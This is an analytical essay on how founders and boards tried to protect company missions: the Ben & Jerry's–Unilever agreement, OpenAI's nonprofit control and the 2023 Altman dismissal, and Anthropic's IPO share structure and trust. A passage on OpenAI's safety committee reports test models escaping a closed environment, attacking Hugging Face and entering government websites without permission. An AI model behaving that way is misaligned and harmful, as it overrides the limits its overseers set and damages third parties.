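Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign on issues such as poverty and military spending. By 2000 the company was publicly traded, and Unilever, a consumer-goods company, offered $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total (Unilever (2000)). The founders said they would have preferred to stay independent but hoped that Unilever would expand the company's social mission.

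Cohen (2022) made the merger agreement public by filing it with a court in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*. The agreement set up an 11-member board for Ben & Jerry's. Seven were independent directors who chose their own successors, an outside investment group named two, and Unilever named one. The chief executive held the last seat. Unilever owned all the shares but had to elect the people these groups put forward, and it couldn't remove an independent director unless most of the other independent directors asked it to.

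The agreement divided the company's decisions between the board and Unilever, and a separate clause listed who could sue over which promises.

| Matter | Who decided | Who, besides the companies, could sue |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors' seats | The independent directors | Directors who lost or were denied a seat, and their colleagues |
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" | Nobody |
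| New products, marketing, use of the name | The chief executive, subject to the board's veto | Nobody |
| Hiring and firing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee | Nobody |
| Budget and annual business plan | Unilever, if talks failed | Nobody |
| Vermont jobs and a living wage | Fixed terms, some for two or five years | Two named directors, at Unilever's expense |
| A one-time gift of $5 million to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation | Fixed terms | The foundation |

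Two Ben & Jerry's directors could sue over staff benefits, jobs, wages and a $5 million fund for small businesses, but not over the board's authority over the mission or the brand. If Unilever overrode the board on either of those, only Ben & Jerry's itself, which Unilever owned, could sue. The directors' right was therefore much narrower than Food Online (2000) suggested in April, when it reported that they could sue at Unilever's expense to protect the social mission.

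The lawyers also took more care over the sale than over what came after it. If Ben & Jerry's broke the agreement in certain ways before closing, it would owe Unilever $11.9 million, because both sides accepted that the damage would be hard to calculate. They set no sum for damage to the social mission, though that is at least as hard to calculate.

### The West Bank decision

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The decision was about where to sell a harmless product, unlike a limit on guns or face recognition, and people disagreed strongly about the reasons for it. The company said that selling in the occupied territory was inconsistent with its values. Israel's government called the decision antisemitic. Cohen and Greenfield, who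 are Jewish, defended it as a protest against the occupation, not against Israel. The licensee, Avi Zinger, said that Israeli law barred him from refusing customers in the settlements.

Unilever objected to the decision but could not easily reverse it, because the board had authority over the use of the brand. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) reports that several American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever shares from their pension funds, and that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the following months. The dispute probably caused only a small part of that fall. Unilever warned in the week of the announcement that rising costs would squeeze its profits, and its shares dropped in January 2022 after investors learned that it had tried to buy a large health-products business.

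In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to Zinger, who could now sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank permanently. The board could veto what the chief executive did with the trademark, but Unilever had made this sale itself. Unilever argued that the agreement gave it responsibility for financial and operational decisions. The board sued in July. The merger agreement stated that any breach would cause irreparable damage, which a judge normally must find before blocking a deal. The judge still refused to block the sale because he saw no proof of such damage. The two sides settled in December, and Zinger kept the business.

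The board had therefore ended up with the opposite of what it wanted. The law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter use this result as a warning against such boards.

Unilever had a reasonable complaint, since it had bought the whole company and directors it couldn't dismiss had made a decision that exposed its other brands to boycotts. The charter also calls the social mission "nonpartisan", which gives an owner some grounds to object when the brand attacks a particular politician. But it also criticizes American military spending and commits the company to seeking "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice". Unilever knew in 2000 that it was buying a company that took political positions.

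### How Ben & Jerry's lost its independent directors

The independent directors sued again in November 2024. They accused Unilever of censoring Ben and Jerry's statements on Gaza and later of suppressing its criticism of President Trump. In 2025 they also alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said that Stever had resigned voluntarily. The agreement allowed Unilever to remove him as long as it first consulted a committee of the board in good faith.

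Greenfield resigned in September 2025. In a letter reported by Fortune (2025), he wrote that the merger agreement had protected the company's values "in perpetuity", but that its independence was now gone. He had no shares to vote and no veto, so he had little leverage beyond his public reputation.

Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would separate its ice cream business (van den Hoek, 2025, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*). Ben and Jerry's new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, became independent in December 2025. The merger agreement binds successors, so the change of owner did not cancel it.

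But Magnum got around the rule against removing directors by limiting their service to nine years and counting the years they had already served. This ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The agreement let independent directors choose their successors, but its section on the board did not cover all of them leaving at once.

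The two sides also accuse each other of misconduct, and no court has decided who is right. Magnum says Mittal was abusive and fostered a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal has sued Magnum and Unilever for defamation, saying they tried to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights. *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, accuses Unilever of threatening the directors and freezing their pay.

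On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf. They can still challenge the new rules on who may serve as a director. The two claims that survived in full concern $2.5 million for Ben & Jerry's and $2 million for Palestinian almond farmers, which the directors say Unilever promised in the 2022 settlement and never paid.

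Ten days later Ben & Jerry's had three new independent directors with backgrounds in areas such as civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Magnum says the brand is thriving and remains a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*). Cohen disagrees. He told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, that the dispute is about whether the company will keep taking "stands that not everybody agrees with". A better test of this than the new directors' backgrounds will be whether they ever publish something Magnum has asked them not to.

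### What breaking each promise cost the buyer

| Promise | Cost of breaking it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp: no ads | Early payment of shares the founders would have earned by staying | The founders left first and lost the shares; ads came in 2025 |
| WhatsApp: independence from Facebook | None known | Data sharing began in 2016 |
| Ben & Jerry's: board controls the brand | No fixed sum | Unilever sold the Israeli business |
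| Ben & Jerry's: directors choose their successors | No fixed sum, but directors can sue | All left by January 2026; part of the case continues |
| Ben & Jerry's: payments under the 2022 settlement | $4.5 million | The claims are going ahead |

The promises about money were the easiest to take to court. A judge can check whether the buyer paid the amount in the contract, whereas the meaning of "primary responsibility" for a social mission is open to dispute. But even a promise of money is weak if the buyer can decide that it no longer applies. Unilever had to fund the Ben & Jerry's Foundation for at least ten years, starting at $1.1 million a year and rising with prices and sales. After that, it could stop if it reasonably found the foundation's work unacceptable. By July 2026 the foundation warned that it might not be able to keep operating without the money, while Magnum said it was "firmly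 committed" to providing it (Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

The independent board at Ben & Jerry's probably influenced its owner for longer than WhatsApp's founders influenced theirs, although the founders had more money at stake. Koum and Acton could only leave, and their clause lost its value within about four years. The board spoke for the brand for two decades, partly because Unilever seldom had a strong reason to stop it. When Unilever did have one, the directors discovered that no one could enforce most of their powers.

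A founder with enough bargaining power could ask for a large fixed payment to an outside charity each time the buyer breaks the promise, and for the charity to have the right to sue. The payment would not shrink as her shares vest or disappear when she quits. She could also keep the trademark outside the company. Ben and Jerry's instead granted Unilever an international license to the brand in 2000, on the day it signed the merger agreement. But a buyer would lower its offer to cover the risk, and the founder would have to persuade her investors to accept less. WhatsApp's investors had a $19 billion offer, and Acton didn't think he could refuse it.

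## OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI's directors had no owner above them, unlike the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, who had powers they could not enforce against the company's owner. They ran a nonprofit that legally controlled the whole company, and on November 17, 2023 they used that control to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later OpenAI announced his return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

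### Why a charity took investors

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. They chose that form partly to avoid any duty to maximize profit, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. Usually only the directors and the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

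Donors pledged $1 billion but gave less than a fifth of it. By 2017 the founders expected to need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. They discussed setting up a for-profit company with Musk, who wanted to control it. The talks failed, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity to investors and give it to staff. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI told them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation."

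Under a 100-fold cap, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The cap would have mattered a great deal if OpenAI had become the most valuable company in history. Until their returns reached the cap, investors gained as much from each extra dollar of profit as they would have in any other company, so the cap gave them little reason to want more caution.

The nonprofit's board kept legal control of the subsidiary. Investors could not elect directors and were warned in their contracts that the mission came first. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

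But OpenAI came to depend on people the board did not control. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $10 billion in early 2023, though a substantial part of that was probably credit for Microsoft's cloud computers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. OpenAI's engineers could easily find work elsewhere, and they held equity that was rapidly gaining value. Investors valued the company at $29 billion in 2023 and $80 billion in early 2024.

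### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members by November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Three other directors had left that year and the board had not replaced them, so four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

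On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman in a video call and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed him.

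On Saturday investors began pressing the directors to bring Altman back. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that there had been a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices.

The employees also had money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares to outside investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Investors now began to pull out of such deals, and some considered valuing their OpenAI equity at zero.

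On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's office to negotiate, wearing a guest badge. The talks failed. Murati had sided with him, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. Nadella later testified that he made the offer to keep OpenAI from collapsing and Microsoft from losing its investment, California Insider reported.

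By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI employees. Sutskever signed too and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman accepted an outside investigation into the events and did not get his board seat back until March 2024. The employees' share sale went ahead a few months after the agreement.

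### Was it about safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It also concluded that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

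That May, Toner added that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that the review had found that safety concerns were not the reason for Altman's firing.

Later testimony supports the finding about trust. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. In May 2026 Murati testified that she had worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Both had supported Altman's return in 2023 and later founded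 competing companies.

Concerns about trust and concerns about safety are harder to separate than the summary suggests. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a new model to go through safety review, but that the top lawyer did not confirm this when she checked with him. The directors met occasionally and relied on Altman for most of what they knew about safety, so they could hardly oversee it if they could not believe him. Still, no public evidence suggests that they dismissed him to stop a particular model.

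### Why legal power was not enough

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* blames the board's defeat on "superstakeholders", the engineers and suppliers who hold equity and can cripple a company by leaving. OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary shareholders, but not from its staff or Microsoft.

The board could choose who ran OpenAI, but it could not make 700 people work for that person. If the directors had held out, most of the staff might have moved to Microsoft, which already had a license to OpenAI's technology, and built similar models there with no nonprofit board above them. In their letter, the staff claimed the directors had said that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That may be true of a charity that exists to prevent harm, but only if the collapse prevents harm, which Nadella's offer to hire them made unlikely.

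DeepMind's founders had hoped to pressure Google with the threat of staff leaving, but hardly anyone left. OpenAI's employees had a much easier choice, because one employer had offered to take them all.

The chapter presents its account as speculation, and there are other explanations. The share sale gave employees a good reason to want Altman back, but many of them also liked him and thought the board had treated him unfairly. The directors gave staff no evidence, surprised their main supplier, and chose an interim chief executive who soon sided with Altman, so a better-prepared board might have won. The fight was also about who should run the company, and nobody was demanding the release of a dangerous product. The episode is strong evidence that legal control isn't enough, but weaker evidence that staff with equity will always defeat a cautious board.

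The chapter suggests changing how AI companies pay people. A company could give employees more shares after three years if it had met its safety goals, and fewer if it had not. Someone would have to measure safety fairly, though, and some harms might appear long after the three years ended. A company could also pay staff in cash, raised by selling bonds that it would not have to repay if it kept to its mission. Few investors would accept such terms, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 alone.

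### The computing power promised to safety researchers

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever led it with another researcher, Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that capacity later grew tenfold, the team's share would be only 2% of the new total. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received even that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

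Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Nobody outside the company could check whether OpenAI had kept the promise, and the researchers' only recourse was to resign.

OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. In February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team, six or seven people whose job was to explain and promote the company's mission. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from late 2026, OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before a serious security failure in July 2026.

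OpenAI can close a team and continue the team's research. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified in May 2026 that other teams were doing some of the work of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. About 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field (2026). That is a respectable number, and it matters more than the teams' names. But a separate team has a budget it can defend and a leader whose resignation makes the news. Researchers who join a product group lose both, and managers can more easily give them other work.

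### What two attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It argued that donations and capped profits could not pay for AI at the scale it planned.

California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, both supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from both states, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. It completed the restructuring that October.

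The table draws on a comparison by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's plans.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What did the nonprofit control? | The management of the whole company | Nothing | Safety and security, and the choice of the company's directors |
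| Did investors' profits have a cap? | Yes | No | No |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. That stake was worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). If all of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 was for new shares, the Foundation's stake was diluted to about 22.3%, although its value rose to about $190 billion.

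The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock called Class N, so diluting its ordinary shares does not weaken its control. As the holder of Class N, only the Foundation can appoint directors. It can also remove them, though critics say others can too. If investors did remove a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

OpenAI made these promises in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) also signed. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary law for public benefit corporations, which lets directors weigh the mission against profit.

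The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own tests. Kolter, who chairs the committee, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

California can also enforce the memorandum from outside the company, which solves a problem that defeated the directors of Ben & Jerry's. The state can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI must give it 21 days' notice before selling control of the company or weakening the Foundation's rights.

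The Foundation keeps its control, however, only while it holds the Class N stock, which its own board may decide to give up. The attorney general would have to be notified but would not have to consent, and would have three weeks to find a legal reason to object. The memorandum also doesn't define "safety and security". A decision to release a model that can write computer viruses surely counts, but it is less clear whether the term covers selling AI to the Pentagon or designing a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking.

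### Two boards with nearly the same members

By the summer of 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise. *Not For Private Gain* (2026) found that six of the ten had business ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards that July, run banks that buy OpenAI's products. Altman had more than $2 billion invested in companies that did business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

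Under the memorandum, OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. On September 9 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who had led its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a nonprofit research center and advised the US government on testing AI. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on the Safety and Security Committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He kept his government post but agreed to stay out of anything there involving OpenAI or model evaluation.

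Christiano understands the technical risks better than almost any other director of a large company. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards, so they could not dismiss the company's board without removing themselves. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, thought the 2025 settlement was better than OpenAI's earlier plan, but she told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" when directors serve on both boards.

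The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 badly misjudged how the staff and Microsoft would react. An advantage of the overlap is that directors who also govern the business are less likely to make that mistake, but they may also be less willing to upset either one.

### Who has stopped a model?

Under OpenAI's published safety rules, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and Altman or someone he names decides whether to release it. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for delays and had caused others by requesting more data. He said nobody at the company had resisted. OpenAI has not said which models it delayed, for how long or why.

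Even so, this is better evidence of real power than most oversight bodies can offer. Dismissing Altman put the whole company and everyone's shares at risk. A delay of a few weeks risks much less, so employees have little reason to revolt. A committee that asks for short delays fairly often may gain more influence than a board that can dismiss the chief executive but dares to do it only once.

The power to halt a release does not help much when the danger arises during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but decided they did not need to stop it. They did not realize their own models were behind the attack until about a week afterward.

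The committee has authority over developing models as well as releasing them, so it could have stopped the test if it had known enough. It is unclear what its members were told. They are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that they had their own staff. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about who does safety research, but that was still an odd description of the body that is supposed to have the final word on safety.

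OpenAI wrote that its managers afterward paused some training for two weeks and restarted the largest run only on August 28, after setting stricter security requirements. They paused the most advanced training again in September, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without permission.

On September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026), the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI worried about what it might do without permission. The article credits the company's researchers with raising the concerns and does not mention the committee.

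These delays count as restraint, but they are weaker evidence of the nonprofit's power. Managers may have acted early because they expected the committee to step in, or because California was investigating the company and another attack would have been a disaster. The written rules did not require them to act. OpenAI had promised to set out the safeguards for its most dangerous class of model before it built one. It was still writing them in August, when it said Astra models might already have reached that level in hacking.

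### Musk's lawsuit

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, when he was already running a competing company, xAI. In the case that went to trial in 2026, he accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the defendants to pay up to $134 billion and Altman and Brockman to be removed, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

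Musk testified that he had supported having a for-profit arm but not letting it overshadow the charity. Altman answered that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Both claims may be true. OpenAI could not have competed on donations alone, but the need for money does not explain why the mission now comes first only in decisions about safety and security.

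In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had waited too long to sue. The verdict was advisory, but the judge had said she would very likely follow it. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. Even Musk, who helped found the nonprofit and gave it tens of millions of dollars, could not get an answer to that question in court. Enforcing the mission remains mostly up to the two attorneys general, who have other duties and must eventually face voters or leave office.

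### The postponed share sale

OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026. On September 11, Altman ruled out a listing that year. He said recent events in AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public", according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026).

He may have meant it. Public shareholders watch quarterly results, and a company that has to delay a model can do so more easily when the delay does not immediately lower its share price.

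But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, and a chief executive with no interest in safety might well have chosen the same date. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told employees in August to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner, so Altman gave up a few months at most. The company had raised $122 billion that spring and did not urgently need more. In a prospectus, OpenAI would also have had to explain the Hugging Face attack while California was investigating it, and describe Altman's personal investments while a congressional committee was asking about them.

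The postponement also put no limit on what OpenAI could build or sell, so it isn't restraint in the sense used here. It does give the Foundation more time to settle whether its powers will survive a listing. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still appoint the board. Investors would then own a company whose directors answered to a charity with no financial stake in it. Some would probably ask for a lower price, or for the Foundation to give up its Class N stock.

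## Founder votes, trusts and foundation ownership

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with two limits on investors' power. Its seven founders jointly control a majority of the general votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. Outside investors can't overrule either. The founders may be able to overrule the trust if employees agree, so for now the company's safety promises depend mostly on the founders. The foundations that own or control Carl Zeiss and Novo Nordisk have outlasted the companies' founders by generations, but there is little evidence that foundations hold back dangerous products.

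### Five classes of shares

Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares in the offering at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. The company has four other classes of shares, which it described on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
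|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |
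| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Ordinary super-voting shares lose their majority once the founders have sold or given away enough of them, but Anthropic's Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote, however many other shares the company issues. Each founder also has about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the controlling vote. The data company Palantir gave its founders a similar share. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported Anthropic's plan in September, when the company was asking shareholders to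 approve it.

The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes. If they can't agree, the votes follow those of the Class A shares, so a 60–40 split among Class A holders becomes a 60–40 split overall. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, departures could leave the same power with fewer people. It now takes four founders to control 50.1% of the votes, but if only three remained, two could do so.

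Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Both supply Anthropic with computing power, and Google also competes with it, so Anthropic had good reason to deny them votes. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company, in Class N shares, into a fund for public benefit.

### Electing the board

The founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote for the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, enough to elect the founders' candidates even if every Class A holder votes for someone else. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that people who own only Class A shares usually can't change the result of a vote. The company has roughly 18 billion shares, of which at most about 12 billion are Class A, so the people who paid $93.5 billion in the offering got around 5% of the general vote.

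The trust fills the other four seats. If its four directors agree, they can outvote the other three and dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive.

One of those four seats is harder for the trust to control. A committee of Anthropic's board can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or block the trust from removing its holder without cause, and send the question to an employee vote. This comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report. Employees might therefore cast the deciding vote in a fight over the chief executive. They could get their way with a ballot, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did to bring Sam Altman back in 2023. They may be more cautious than OpenAI's staff were, since many joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, but they also have a financial interest because they own shares.

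The trust has hardly used its majority so far, having held it for only about a month. Directors it had chosen first outnumbered the others, four to three, on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, as Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noted in an online discussion. One of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, leaving three directors on each side, and his seat was still empty in late October. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

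### What it would take to remove the trust

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Reports have put the threshold at 85% of the votes. That figure comes from an older charter, which also allowed a second route requiring the support of 75% of the founders' voting stock, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another LessWrong post, explained that changing the charter also required the approval of three-quarters of the directors. On a board of seven that means six, so any two directors could have blocked a change.

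Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that would let shareholders override the trust. Even converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Any power to dissolve the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Its terms were still secret on October 22, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article.

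The prospectus came out four days later. Mowshowitz read it closely and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. That would explain why Anthropic created a class of employee shares that vote on only a few matters. If he is right, outside investors can't save the trust or remove it.

Investors would have a role if the old 85% rule also applied to the new shares. The Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote, so they would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the remaining votes. They would need slightly less than that from other shareholders, because they own about 14% of the Class A shares themselves.

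| Votes that count toward the 85% | Founders' share of those votes | Support they need from everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All, ignoring the founders' Class A shares | 50.1% | 70% |
| All, including the founders' Class A shares | About 57% | About 65% |
| Class A only | About 14% | About 83% |

Nobody could reach 85% without the founders if the Class F share counted. If only Class A counted, other shareholders would need almost every vote the founders didn't hold. Either rule protects the trust from a hostile hedge fund, but it is much less safe from the founders, whose power it was presumably meant in part to limit.

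### Who can stop a model release?

The trustees can't order Anthropic to hold a model back. The company said in its prospectus that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise and replace directors, who can then replace the chief executive. Making these replacements could take weeks, while managers can release a finished model in an afternoon.

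The trust has a right to advance notice of some decisions. Under the September charter, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and selling a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors. But letting customers use a model over the internet doesn't transfer it to them, so an ordinary release probably wouldn't require notice.

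The board's role in releases is unclear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on releases. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, a commentary in Fortune, argued that the prospectus shows who can pause a release, but that investors should ask whether this authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Both could be right if executives hold the power and the board steps in only when it chooses to.

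OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a particular model without dismissing anyone, but nearly everyone who oversees the company also runs it. Anthropic's trustees are more independent, but a trustee who wanted a three-week delay would have to persuade managers or threaten to change the board. Few people would start a fight over control of a $1.5 trillion company for so short a delay.

Anthropic's contracts also limit what any board could do, including one with new directors chosen by the trust. The company owes about $70.7 billion under them in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. The listing makes a pause easier to afford for a while, since Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from it and a private share sale on the same day.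 But its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a longer period, and it can meet them only by selling a great deal of AI.

### What the trustees have done

The trust has acted publicly mainly by appointing members of Anthropic's board. Besides Narasimhan, it has appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. The trustees also choose their own successors for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

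The trustees reportedly also had a part in Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model in 2026. If they asked for the limit, the decision is the best evidence so far that the trust can restrain the company, but they may only have approved a plan that managers brought to them, which would be weak evidence of what would happen in a disagreement. There is no public case of the trust forcing managers to do something they opposed.

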